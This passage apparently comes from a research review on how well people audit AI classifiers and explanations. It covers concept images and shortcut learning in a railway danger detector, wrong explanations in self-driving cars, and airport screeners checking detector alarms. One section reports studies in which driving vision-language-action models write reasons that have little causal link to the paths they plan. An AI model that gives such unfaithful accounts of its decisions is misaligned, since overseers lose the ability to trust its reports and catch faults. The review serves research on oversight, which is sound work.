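If the classifier uses a person's distance to the track, its concept images should show people about as far from the track as the person in the photograph. If it ignores the background, the backgrounds in its concept images will vary as they do in the dataset.

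As an example with invented numbers, suppose a dataset has four equally common backgrounds that are independent of everything else in the images. If the classifier ignores the background, each concept image has a 1 in 4 chance of showing the same one as the photograph. The chance that all five concept images match is (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024, and the chance that at least four match is 1 in 64. An auditor who sees five matches therefore has good reason to suspect that the background affected the decision.

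This reasoning depends on the dataset. If 80% of the images show the same stretch of line, a photograph taken there will have five matches by chance about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The backgrounds are also least likely to be independent in the cases where a classifier is most likely to learn a shortcut. Suppose every image of a person close to the track also shows the signal box. A classifier that uses only distance would then produce five concept images with signal boxes, and so would a classifier that uses only the signal box. To tell the two classifiers apart, the auditor needs concept images from a collection in which people are close to the track in many different places.

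Müller and Klausing avoided this problem by deciding what each set of concept images should suggest. These are the four clearest patterns:

| Distance, direction and action | Background | What the classifier seems to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Varied | The relevant features only (sound) |
| Repeated | Repeated | The relevant features and the background (overfitting) |
| Varied | Repeated | The background only (shortcut) |
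| Varied | Varied | None of the four features |

Someone who follows this logic should prefer repeated distances, directions and actions but varied backgrounds. Müller and Klausing doubted that participants would, because people in the earlier experiment had preferred precise matches. They thought participants would more likely be indifferent to the background or even prefer it to repeat.

### What the ratings show

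Participants preferred repetition in all three relevant features, and most strongly in distance:

| Feature | Average rating when repeated | Average rating when varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the difference for the background was not (p = .100). Müller and Klausing conclude that participants generally didn't seem to care whether the classifier used the background.

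As *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* explains, a study can miss a real effect if it has too few participants or their answers vary too much, so a non-significant result shows only an absence of evidence for a difference, not proof of indifference. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* gives an example of better practice, which is to report the confidence interval and consider whether it includes effects that would matter.

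The published figures are enough to calculate this interval. The test statistic for the background was F = 2.8, and its square root, about 1.67, is the difference divided by its standard error. Dividing the 1.4-point difference by 1.67 gives a standard error of about 0.84 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 3.1 points.

Participants may therefore have been indifferent on average or preferred repeated backgrounds by up to about 3 points. A preference for varied backgrounds of more than about 0.3 points does not fit the data well. The evidence that participants did not prefer varied backgrounds is thus stronger than the evidence that they were indifferent, and the lack of that preference matters more for an audit.

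An average near zero could also result from two groups with opposite preferences. To check this, Müller and Klausing counted the participants whose average ratings for repeated and varied backgrounds differed by at least 5 points. Of the 59 participants, 40 showed no such difference, 14 preferred repetition and 5 preferred variation.

Even those five may not have been looking for repeated backgrounds. If each person's ratings varied with a standard deviation of 20 points for reasons unrelated to the background (an assumed figure), then with 64 ratings of each kind, chance alone would produce a difference of at least 5 points for about nine of the 59 people, four or five in each direction. On that assumption, the number who preferred variation (five) is about what chance would produce, while the number who preferred repetition (14) is higher. Perhaps nobody consistently marked the classifier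 down for relying on the background.

Müller and Klausing draw the same conclusion in a later version of the paper, whose abstract they have published in the University of California's eScholarship repository. As of early October 2026, there appeared to be no published replication or reply, so these figures come from a single sample.

### Overfitting and shortcuts

The overall averages combine sets of concept images that suggest different faults. Müller and Klausing therefore also compared repeated and varied backgrounds for each combination of the other features:

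| Distance | Direction | Action | Preference for a repeated background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Repeated | Repeated | None found (p = .696) |
| Varied | Repeated | Repeated | Yes (p = .043) |
| Varied | Varied | Repeated | Yes (p < .001) |
| Varied | Varied | Varied | None found (p > .07) |

In the remaining four combinations, the background made no significant difference either.

The first row compares a sound classifier with an overfitted one. A careful evaluator has the clearest reason to prefer variation in this comparison, but participants showed no sign of that preference.

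Müller and Klausing's harsher conclusion is that participants even rewarded shortcuts. When the concept images varied in distance, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same (p = .010). When distance was repeated, the background made no significant difference (p = .899).

But the preferences in the table were significant only when the action was repeated too. In the last row, the concept images shared only the background with the photograph, and participants did not reliably prefer the repeated background. Because this row is the purest case of a shortcut, the experiment provides no clear evidence that people favor a classifier for using only the background.

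The right preference is also less obvious in these cases. In the third row, one classifier seems to rely on the person's action and the background, and the other on the action alone. Neither uses the person's distance from the track, so an auditor should reject both, and rating one a few points higher may do little harm. In the first row, by contrast, an auditor should approve one classifier and reject the other.

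The interactions are also statistically uncertain. The analysis had five factors: the four features and whether the participant agreed with the decision. This produces 31 separate tests, so one or two would be expected to fall below p = .05 by chance if none of the factors had any effect. *Hidden Multiplicity in Multiway ANOVA* (2014) argues that researchers who explore data in this way shouldn't compare each p-value with .05 as if it came from the only test.

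Müller and Klausing had predicted that relevance would affect how strongly people preferred repetition, but not these particular combinations. Of the 15 possible interactions that involve the background, they report three as significant, with p-values of .014, .046 and .039. None of these meets the threshold of p < .0033 set by a simple correction for 15 tests. Still, chance would on average produce fewer than one significant result among 15, so the pattern may be real. It would need to be replicated in a new experiment before anyone designed an audit around it.

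### An easier question

The first explanation Müller and Klausing discuss is *substitution*, the tendency to answer an easier question instead of a difficult one. To evaluate the classifier's reasons, participants had to compare five images with a photograph, notice what stayed the same, infer that the classifier used it, and consider whether that would cause mistakes elsewhere. It is much easier to ask whether the images show the things that matter for danger. Someone who asks this instead will check the person's distance and direction and ignore the background, because it doesn't make the scene dangerous.

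This would explain why participants were most sensitive to distance and least sensitive to the background. It also fits Müller's experiments with highlights, in which many participants seemed to judge a person detector by whether it would prevent collisions. But it doesn't explain why a repeated background sometimes raised the rating, since people who ignore the background should ignore it in every combination.

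Müller and Klausing offer two possible reasons for this. One is that participants may have wanted at least something to match, and so gave some credit to a classifier that recognised the scene even if it got the distance and direction wrong. If so, the preference should have been strongest when nothing else matched, but participants showed no reliable preference in that case.

The other possible reason is that people who want to point out one difference to someone else usually keep everything else the same, so a constant background may have made the differences in direction or distance easier to see. Müller and Klausing call this highly speculative. It also assumes that participants treated the concept images as if someone had chosen them to make a point, although they had been told in the video that the images were chosen because they activated the AI in a similar way.

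A general liking for similar images probably isn't the whole explanation. Participants who preferred repeated directions also tended to prefer repeated actions (r = .61), but preferences for the background didn't correlate reliably with any of the others. With 59 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a weak correlation.

More simply, participants may have answered the question they were asked, which was "How well has the AI done its job?" The AI's job was to decide whether a scene was dangerous. If it correctly reported danger for a man beside the track, it had done its job in that scene, even if it relied on the wall behind him. That reliance would cause harm in other scenes, where the wall is missing. A participant could have noticed the repeated wall, disapproved of the AI's reliance on it and still given a high rating for the correct decision.

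The ratings therefore can't show which step of the evaluation failed. If participants didn't notice the repetition, a better display might help. If they noticed it but didn't know that it was a bad sign, they needed better instructions. If they knew but didn't think it should affect the score, the question needs to change. Müller and Klausing doubt that instructions alone would be enough, because the video had already warned participants about concept images that are too similar. However, its example was a dog classifier, and participants may not have applied the warning to railway scenes.

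The order of the trials may also have made the fault harder to recognise. The simulated classifier seemed to use the background in half the trials and ignore it in the other half, in random order. A real classifier with a strong shortcut would repeatedly produce suspicious concept images, and an auditor might become concerned after the tenth set even if the first nine seemed acceptable. Participants in the experiment could not build up such evidence because they never saw one consistent classifier.

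Müller and Klausing acknowledge that still images and a simulated AI differ from a real evaluation. Their participants were also novices. Experts would not necessarily be stricter about reliance on the background, since train drivers have good reasons to consider the surroundings on a real line.

### Asking which features the classifier uses

A more direct test is to ask people which features matter to a classifier. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) did this in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, using computer-generated animals made of blocks. A network had to distinguish two kinds of animal by the position of their legs, but it had also learned to use the animals' colour, which was related to the kind of animal in ambiguous cases. The background colour was unrelated to the kind of animal. The researchers could establish which attributes the network relied on by changing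 one at a time and measuring the effect on the network.

Their analysis included 192 lay participants, who said whether each of five attributes was relevant or irrelevant to the system. One group saw images sorted by how certain the network was about them, without any further explanation. Another saw counterfactuals, which are versions of an image that software has gradually altered to change the network's output. The third saw rows of concept images with coloured regions. These are the shares of correct answers:

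| What participants saw | Background | Animal's colour | All five attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted images | 95.8% | 59.2% | 80.8% |
| Counterfactuals | 79.0% | 82.3% | 84.5% |
| Concept images | 18.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% |

Participants who saw concept images did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Most of them thought the network used the background, and most thought it didn't use the animal's colour.

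The concept images were probably responsible for much of the poor results in Sixt and colleagues' study. The coloured regions often covered the whole animal, so they couldn't separate its colour from its shape, and the concepts were only weakly related to the network's output. In the railway experiment, the concept images followed a clear rule and were easier to interpret. Sixt and colleagues' results therefore don't show that railway participants would have answered a direct question incorrectly, but they do show that asking directly doesn't guarantee correct answers.

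An auditor could easily check for reliance on the background, without any concept images, by sorting test images from "certainly dangerous" to "certainly not dangerous" according to the classifier's output and looking for scenery that is common at one end and rare at the other. Sorting images this way worked well for recognising that the background was irrelevant, but only 59% of participants discovered that colour mattered.

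Some participants expected a relevant feature to look the same in every image. One argued that if colour were relevant, all animals of one kind would have the same colour. Most people who reasoned like this missed the influence of colour. An auditor who applied the same rule to concept images would dismiss a set in which four out of five images show the signal box, even though that can be strong evidence of a shortcut.

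People may also accept a fault they know about. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, participants considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Auditors therefore need to ask separately whether the classifier uses a feature and whether it should.

An experiment outside image classification shows how hard it can be to infer a simple rule from examples. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, made a model that predicted that Black male law graduates would fail the bar exam and all other graduates would pass. Each of 83 lay participants saw eight candidates' profiles, including their race and gender, with the model's predictions. Three partly identified what the model relied on, and none identified it fully.

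Extra information made people less likely to mention problems with race or gender. Of the 28 people who saw only the profiles, the predictions and basic facts about the model's origin, 12 mentioned them, but fewer did in the groups that also saw accuracy figures or charts. The extra information was correct, but it didn't help anyone assess the model's fairness, and the people who saw the most of it agreed with the model most often (82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups). It is hard to work out a rule from eight profiles, so an auditor with hundreds of images has a better chance. But heat maps, confidence scores and accuracy figures may similarly distract the auditor from noticing a repeated background.

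Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, ask experts for a different kind of judgement. A concept bottleneck model first measures concepts that people can interpret, such as "beach" or "grass", and then bases its decision on them. An expert inspects the concepts and marks the ones the model shouldn't use. The software removes these, then retrains the model because the remaining concepts may still contain some of the same information.

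The expert can object to a single concept by removing it, rather than giving the whole system a lower score. They can also keep a concept that others consider irrelevant if they know it will be useful in practice. For example, a railway expert might remove "brick wall" but keep "missing fence". This approach would suit a danger classifier only if its concepts were clear enough to judge one by one, which is harder to achieve for a person's distance to the track than for a patch of grass.

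### Shortcuts that never look the same twice

Müller and Klausing find their result especially worrying because the repeated backgrounds were so obvious. A real classifier might rely on sunny weather or rural scenery instead. If it relied on rural scenery, its concept images could show five different places, with no wall or signal box appearing twice, and an auditor would have to realise that all five were rural.

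Nobody may have thought of that possibility beforehand. People who examine a finished model often don't know which irrelevant attribute it uses, as *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) points out. Features behind demographic bias can also be too diffuse to locate in one consistent part of an image, according to *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026). Sunlight would pose a similar problem because it affects the whole scene.

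Ordinary accuracy tests may not expose the fault either, because test images often contain the same misleading relationships as the training images (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026).

An auditor who looks for any shared property will also find many that are shared only by chance. Suppose there are 20 independent properties, such as sunny or cloudy and rural or urban, each with two equally common values. For any one property, all five concept images will match the photograph by chance in 1 of 32 cases. But all five will match it on at least one of the 20 properties in about 47% of explanations, even if the classifier is sound.

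Concept images sometimes share a property because most of the collection has it. Tagiew and colleagues recorded RailGoerl24 in a single day, so concept images drawn only from that collection would tend to show similar weather whatever the classifier relied on. An auditor needs to know how common a property is in the whole collection before objecting that it recurs in the concept images.

Counting how often a feature appears in the concept images for many decisions would help to separate coincidences from shortcuts, because only a shortcut should keep recurring. Suppose half the images in a collection are sunny, but 90% of the concept images for "dangerous" decisions are. The auditor should first check whether the dangerous scenes in the collection are mostly sunny anyway. If they aren't, there is good reason to test the classifier on cloudy scenes.

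Software can do some of this searching. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a method for sound recordings. The method isolates the segments that explain a classifier's decisions, uses several AI models to describe them in words, and uses a language model to find recurring concepts. In one case, it revealed that a classifier relied on laughter to recognise applause.

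A similar tool for railway images could flag descriptions, such as "brick building" or "sunny weather", that keep recurring in the concept images for dangerous scenes. An auditor would no longer have to spot the repetition, but would still have to decide whether it was a problem. The tool might describe an image wrongly or leave out the detail that matters, so the auditor would also have to test any suspected shortcut on edited images.

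## Driving explanations in words, and what people do when they are wrong

Software that explains itself in words can describe a scene wrongly, and someone then has to notice the error. Researchers have studied this mainly with self-driving cars that tell passengers what they are doing and why. Passengers are not auditors, but they know roads well enough to judge much of what they hear. They lose confidence in a car whose explanations are wrong. It is much less clear whether they would also make better decisions about when to intervene, because the experiments did not let them.

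### Vague and specific announcements

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, asked whether passengers might feel safer if a car's explanations were vague. The announcement "vehicle ahead on my lane" is less informative than "van ahead on my lane", but it remains true when the system mistakes a car for a van, so it doesn't reveal the error.

The 39 participants, 28 of them licensed drivers, wore virtual reality headsets in a driving simulator and took three rides of about four minutes in a self-driving car. A voice announced what was ahead and gave reasons for the car's actions, such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane."

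On one ride, all the announcements were vague. Traffic lights became "traffic signs", pedestrians became "road users" and everything else that moved became a "vehicle". The other two rides had specific announcements. On one of these, 1 of 22 announcements was wrong, a rate the researchers based on published results for real classifiers. On the other, 12 of 24 were wrong. For example, the voice called a pedestrian a cyclist, or reported that a green traffic light was switched off. The researchers had edited the announcements, and the errors never affected the driving. The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on all three rides.

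Participants rated their feelings after each ride on scales from 1 to 7. During the ride, they pressed a button whenever a decision or an explanation made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. These are the averages:

| | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Felt anxious | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Felt like taking over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
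| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Passengers didn't feel safer with vague announcements than with specific ones that were all correct except one. When half the specific announcements were wrong, passengers felt clearly more anxious than on either of the other rides, and less safe than on the ride with one error.

The evidence on taking over is weaker. Omeiza and colleagues expected participants to want to take over more as the number of errors increased, but the difference between the two specific rides was not significant. They report a significant difference between the vague ride and the ride with 12 errors (p = .017), but the average ranks in their table suggest that this p-value is not corrected for the three comparisons. The corrected value would be about .05. Each kind of announcement also had its own route through the simulated town, so the routes may have contributed to all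 of these differences.

One participant wrote that general words such as "vehicle" made the car seem to understand its surroundings better, because the explanation was correct. This impression could mislead someone overseeing the car, since "road user" is also correct when the system has mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist. Omeiza and colleagues suggest that specific explanations could help remote operators recognise when to take control and help developers improve the system, but their experiment tested only passengers.

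### Wrong explanations for faultless driving

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) varied which part of the explanation was wrong. The study appeared at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in 2025. Its 232 participants came from across the United States, many from a pool of undergraduates, and their average age was 23.6. They watched simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds online, with explanations shown on the dashboard and spoken by a computer voice.

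Each participant saw nine scenes, each in three versions with identical driving. The researchers dropped three scenes from the analysis because the car had made a mistake, such as speeding. The table shows an example of each version and the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. The last row shows the share of answers in which participants would rather rely on the car than take control.

| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
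|---|---|---|---|
| Example, with a pedestrian crossing | "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." | "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." | "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

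Wrong explanations reduced participants' confidence in the driving even though the driving was the same, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues. The participants may have had good reason to be less confident, because a system that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, or announces a merge while the car is braking, has a fault that could affect the driving in another situation. Their confidence fell by a further 0.45 points when the announced action would have caused a crash if the car had carried it out.

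The same reasoning would mislead them if a separate program wrote the explanations and had no influence on the driving. Kaufman and colleagues consider showing passengers separate indicators for the explanations and the driving, but warn that separate indicators could also mislead them if the two are connected.

The effects may not be the same size in a real car. Participants saw every scene three times with different explanations, so they could recognise a wrong one by comparison and could easily guess what the study was about. A real passenger would hear only one explanation of each scene. Participants' general trust in self-driving cars hardly changed over the experiment, although afterwards they felt they understood the cars' decisions less well.

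### What a passenger can check

The announcement "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" implies that the car is braking because of the pedestrian. A passenger can feel the braking and see the pedestrian, but to check the cause, the passenger would have to know whether the car would have braked if the road had been empty.

Suppose three cars brake while a woman walks over a zebra crossing:

| Why the car brakes | Announcement | What the passenger notices |
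|---|---|---|
| The system has detected a pedestrian | "Pedestrian crossing" | Nothing wrong |
| The system has detected her but classified her as a cyclist | "Cyclist crossing" | An error |
| The system brakes at every zebra crossing, and a separate program describes the scene | "Pedestrian crossing" | Nothing wrong |

The passenger objects only to the second car, even though its announcement matches what the system detected. The third car is the most worrying because it relies on a shortcut and may not brake for someone who crosses the road elsewhere.

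All the wrong explanations in the two driving experiments were of the second kind and contradicted something participants could see. This probably explains much of the contrast with Müller and Klausing's railway experiment, in which people did not rate a classifier lower for relying on the background. The driving experiments show how passengers respond to a wrong description of the road, but provide no evidence that passengers would notice a false cause.

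### Right answers with wrong reasons

People who know little about a subject may not notice when a description is wrong. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, studied this with buildings instead of driving. They asked 160 people, recruited online, to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six buildings alone, then twelve with or without an AI's help, then six more alone. At the end, they described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

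The AI's answers were always right. Depending on the group, participants saw no AI output, only its answers, or its answers with right or wrong explanations. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The wrong ones mentioned features that fitted the picture but belonged to a different style.

| | No AI | Answers only | Right explanations | Wrong explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in the main task | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
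| Correct afterwards, alone | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
| Score for the descriptions | 57.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that people learn flawed reasoning from wrong explanations even when the advice is right. They call this a *misinformation effect*, a term from memory research for the way misleading information distorts what people remember. The data only partly support this conclusion. Participants who saw wrong explanations described the styles significantly worse than those who saw only the answers (p = .046), but not significantly worse than those who saw right explanations (p = .104) or had no AI.

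The evidence that wrong explanations damaged people's ability to do the task alone is weaker still. Afterwards, the group with wrong explanations scored 9 points lower than the group with right ones (p = .085). The preprint, *Don't be Fooled* (2024), counted this as support for the hypothesis, but the published article does not. Both groups improved, by 11.2 points with wrong explanations and 13.7 with right ones. These published gains imply that almost 7 points of the 9-point difference existed before anyone had seen an explanation.

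The clearest effect appeared during the main task, where people with wrong explanations gave fewer correct answers than people with right ones (p = .021). The AI's answers were all correct, so some participants must have rejected correct answers. They could open a description of the styles at any time, and some may have noticed that the explanation didn't fit and rejected the AI's answer for that reason.

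Wrong explanations don't seem to have reduced trust in the AI much. Converted to percentages, trust averaged 47% with wrong explanations, 49% with right ones and 45% with answers only. Kaufman's participants could compare an explanation with the road in front of them, whereas most people know little about Art Deco.

### Noticing, trusting and acting

An overseer who notices a wrong explanation may or may not trust the system less, and one who trusts it less may or may not make better decisions. The three experiments measured different parts of this:

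| | Noticing an error | Trusting less | Acting better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omeiza and colleagues | Indirectly, from comments and button presses | Ratings of safety, anxiety and the wish to take over | Not measured, because passengers couldn't take over |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Indirectly, from satisfaction with the explanation | Ratings of comfort and confidence, and a stated preference for control | Not measured |
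| Spitzer and colleagues | Not measured | A questionnaire | Accuracy with and without the AI, but for buildings |

The written comments in the simulator study are the best evidence that people noticed the errors. After the ride with 12 errors, 25 of the 39 participants described the explanations as implausible, compared with 3 after the ride with one error. The button presses are harder to interpret. Participants pressed about five times on the ride with 12 errors, so they marked at most 41% of the errors, but they may have noticed others that didn't bother them. They also pressed about twice on the vague ride, which had no audible errors.

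A stronger wish to take over doesn't mean better judgement. The car drove faultlessly in both driving experiments, so passengers were safest leaving it alone. A fairer test would let people intervene, and would include some rides where a wrong explanation is a sign of a coming driving mistake and others where it is harmless. Researchers could then measure sensitivity by counting justified and needless interventions.

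People's preferences are a poor substitute for such a test. Kaufman and colleagues cite a simulator study by Koo and colleagues, in which drivers were safest when they heard both what the car was doing and why, but preferred to hear only why.

### Reasons written by language models

In the newest driving systems, a single model may process the camera images, write a reason in ordinary language and then plan the car's path. Engineers call these vision-language-action models. The path may not follow from the reason, even though the reason comes first. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of such systems, warns that the reasoning can be a coherent story with no causal link to the final decision. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) defines an explanation as *faithful* if it reflects the process behind the decision.

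Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four of these models for faithfulness. They changed the reason a model had written and had the model plan a new path from the same images. For example, they replaced a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with one stating that the path was clear. If the planned path depends on the reason, it should change a lot.

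A model may also react to new wording that means the same. The researchers therefore subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

Δ = d(changed meaning) − d(paraphrase)

Here d is the distance between the new path and the original one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reversing the meaning of the stated reason moves the path by 0.5 metres and paraphrasing it moves the path by 0.3 metres. The meaning then accounts for the 0.2-metre difference. If blanking out the camera images moves the path by 4 metres, the meaning has 5% of the effect of the images.

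In all four models, changing the meaning had little effect on the path compared with blanking the cameras. This doesn't make the models unsafe, because a car that can see a pedestrian should ignore a sentence saying that the road is clear. But if the car would have stopped whatever the sentence said, a passenger can't learn from the sentence why it stopped. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so an effect that is small by comparison may still be more than nothing. Manalu and colleagues note that no single measure settles whether reasoning is faithful.

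They also removed the object named in the reason from the images and had the model write a new reason and plan a new path. This comes close to testing whether the car would have slowed down without the pedestrian, which a passenger would need to know. The software had to erase shadows and reflections too, and the researchers discarded images in which a trace remained, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights. They conclude from both tests that the stated reasoning is only weakly connected to the driving.

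The car's actions can also change while its stated reason stays the same. *Seeing Is Not Steering* cites research on Alpamayo-R1, one of the four models, in which small changes to the images had this effect, in some cases causing collisions. A passenger who checked the stated reason against the road might find nothing wrong with it.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify which things in a scene affect the car. At a green light, for instance, the light affects the car now, a pedestrian at the kerb could soon affect it, and a parked car at the roadside does not. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered well were not reliably better at planning a path for an altered scene. With so few models, however, a correlation had to exceed about 0.55 to be significant, so the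 benchmark could have missed a moderate link. The benchmark also compares models with each other, whereas Manalu and colleagues tested whether a model's path depends on its own stated reason.

Language models are beginning to describe railway scenes too. *RailVQA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of more than 21,000 questions about views from a train cab, some based on the images from Görlitz. A model has to describe the scene, reason about it, propose what the train should do and give a final answer. A second language model scores the text on 12 criteria by comparing it with reference answers.

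Such a score measures how good the reasoning looks, not whether it produced the answer. An auditor could check whether it did with the same deletion test, by removing a person from the image and seeing whether the model still recommended braking.

### Testing people on false reasons

Research on how people respond to these texts has focused on trust. Kim and Park (2025), in *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance*, had 45 experienced drivers describe three dangerous situations and then read descriptions of the same situations by a system based on GPT-4. The drivers trusted the system more afterwards. But the study included no deliberately false descriptions, so it can't show whether those would have lowered their trust.

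Developers of passenger systems often treat trust as the goal. *What's Happening* (2025) presents a language model that explains a car's actions, and evaluates how much the model improves passengers' trust. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar system and evaluates its explanations only qualitatively. Few experiments seem to have tested whether people notice when a language model in a car or train gives a false reason.

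People can find errors in what a language model writes about a road scene when checking is their job. For CausalDriveBench, a language model drafted a diagram of what was affecting the car in each scene, and human reviewers changed at least one thing in 46% of 3,189 diagrams. This figure doesn't measure how much they missed. The reviewers also had images and map data, and they were checking claims about the scene rather than about why a model had made a decision.

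An experiment on false causes would need reasons that fit the scene but had no effect on the decision. Researchers could find them with the deletion test. If a model's stated reason for slowing is a pedestrian, but it plans the same path after the pedestrian is deleted from the image, the reason is probably false. One group of participants could see only the original scene and the stated reason, as a passenger would. A second group could also see the edited scene and the path planned for it, so they would have a fair chance of recognising the false reason.

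## Staff who check automatic alarms at airports and stations

Müller's lay participants rated a detector for its misses and false alarms but did not have to act on its output. Airport security screeners do this in their work. They have a few seconds to look at an X-ray image of a bag, sometimes marked by a detector, and decide whether a colleague should search the bag. Three experiments with more than 300 screeners tested how well they check these marks. The railway evidence is weaker and comes mainly from a year-long camera trial at a London station, which was not an experiment on the staff.

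### A red frame on an X-ray image

An explosives detector for cabin baggage draws a red frame on the X-ray image around anything that might be explosive. According to *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) from CASRA, a research centre in Zurich, most countries that use these detectors send every bag with a frame straight to a second search, while some let the screener dismiss the frame first. CASRA's researchers have studied the arrangement in which screeners can overrule the detector.

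Like Müller's highlights, the frame shows where the system found something but not why, so the screener has to judge the object from the same image. A complete bomb has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and wires as well as the explosive, and screeners train to recognise these parts. Explosive material on its own often looks like a harmless organic lump, so when the system frames one, the screener has little to check it against.

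### Overruling a detector that was right

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested 100 screeners from one international airport and analysed the results of 98. About half had more than a year's experience. Each judged 384 images, which included 16 bombs, 16 guns and 16 knives, all hidden inside laptops or other electrical devices. One group saw the devices in trays and had no detector to help them. A second group saw the devices in trays and had a detector, and a third saw them in packed bags and had a detector.

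The detector was a simulation, and X-ray experts placed the frames by hand. They marked 12 of the 16 bombs (75%) and 34 harmless images, a false-alarm rate of 9%. (The article gives the detector's overall accuracy as both 90% and 83%, but these counts fit 90%.)

The frames helped the second group find more bombs than the first, but they also nearly doubled the rate at which screeners objected to harmless images. Even with frames, screeners found only about half the bombs in trays and about 40% of those in bags. Searching every item marked with a frame, without asking a screener, would have found 75% of the bombs.

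The table shows how often screeners reported a threat:

| What the image contained | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb with a frame | 58% | 46% |
| No threat, but a frame | 13% | 8% |
| Bomb without a frame | 40% | 18% |
| No threat and no frame | 9% | 3% |

Screeners clearly did not accept or reject frames at random. The first two rows give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.33 for trays and 1.30 for bags, so screeners may have been almost as good at telling true frames from false ones in packed bags as in trays, but they seem to have wanted more evidence before reporting anything in bags. These are rough calculations from group averages, and the difference between 13% and 8% could be chance.

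When the detector missed a bomb, screeners missed it too in 60% of cases with trays and 82% with bags. Huegli and colleagues conclude that screeners relied too much on the absence of a frame. That is plausible, but each screener saw only four such bombs. The figures also cover only the two groups that had a detector, so we can't tell how many of the same bombs screeners would have missed without one.

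### How often screeners follow an alarm

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, compared three simulated detectors with 122 screeners. The first resembled the machines then in use, the second raised fewer false alarms but missed more, and the third imitated an airport that switches the detector on for only a quarter of bags. CASRA's summary gives these figures:

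| Detector | Explosives marked | False-alarm rate | Alarms that were real | Alarms that screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like those in use | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The share of alarms that screeners followed was close to the share that were real. The shares would also match if screeners had judged every alarm correctly, but with the first detector they ignored about half of the true alarms for explosives without other bomb parts. They followed more of the alarms for complete bombs, which they could recognise themselves, and found 79 to 88% of these bombs whichever detector they had.

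CASRA calls this a *cry-wolf effect*, in which people start to ignore true alarms after many false ones. The difference between the two kinds of target suggests that the effect does most harm where people can't check the alarm for themselves.

Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond when fewer than half of a detector's alarms are real. For CASRA, this means telling screeners to send every marked bag to a second search. Screeners would still look for things the detector had missed, but could no longer dismiss its alarms.

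### A frame in the wrong place

A detector can also mark a harmless object in a bag that contains a threat elsewhere. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 screeners on this and analysed data from 99. Their simulated detector looked only for explosives. It marked 48 of 64 bombs (75%) and 32 of the 470 other images (7%), so 60% of its alarms were correct.

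All three groups used a detector with these rates, and only the position of the 32 wrong frames differed. In one group, all 32 were in bags without a threat. In another, all 32 were in bags with a gun or a knife, but around something else. In the third group, half were of each kind.

Screeners found fewer knives, by about 8 percentage points, in the two groups where wrong frames appeared in bags with weapons. The results were less clear for guns, which are easier to see. The wrong frames didn't affect the share of bombs screeners found, which was 90 to 93% in every group. Screeners also found most of the bombs that the detector had missed, unlike the screeners in 2022, who were looking for bombs inside electronic devices.

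The 8 points are an average over all the knife images. Only half of the second group's knife images had a misplaced frame, so the loss in those images may have been about twice as large. But the third group did no better, although only a quarter of its knife images had a misplaced frame. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners in the second group learned to search the rest of the bag whenever a frame looked wrong, while those in the third group couldn't rely on this.

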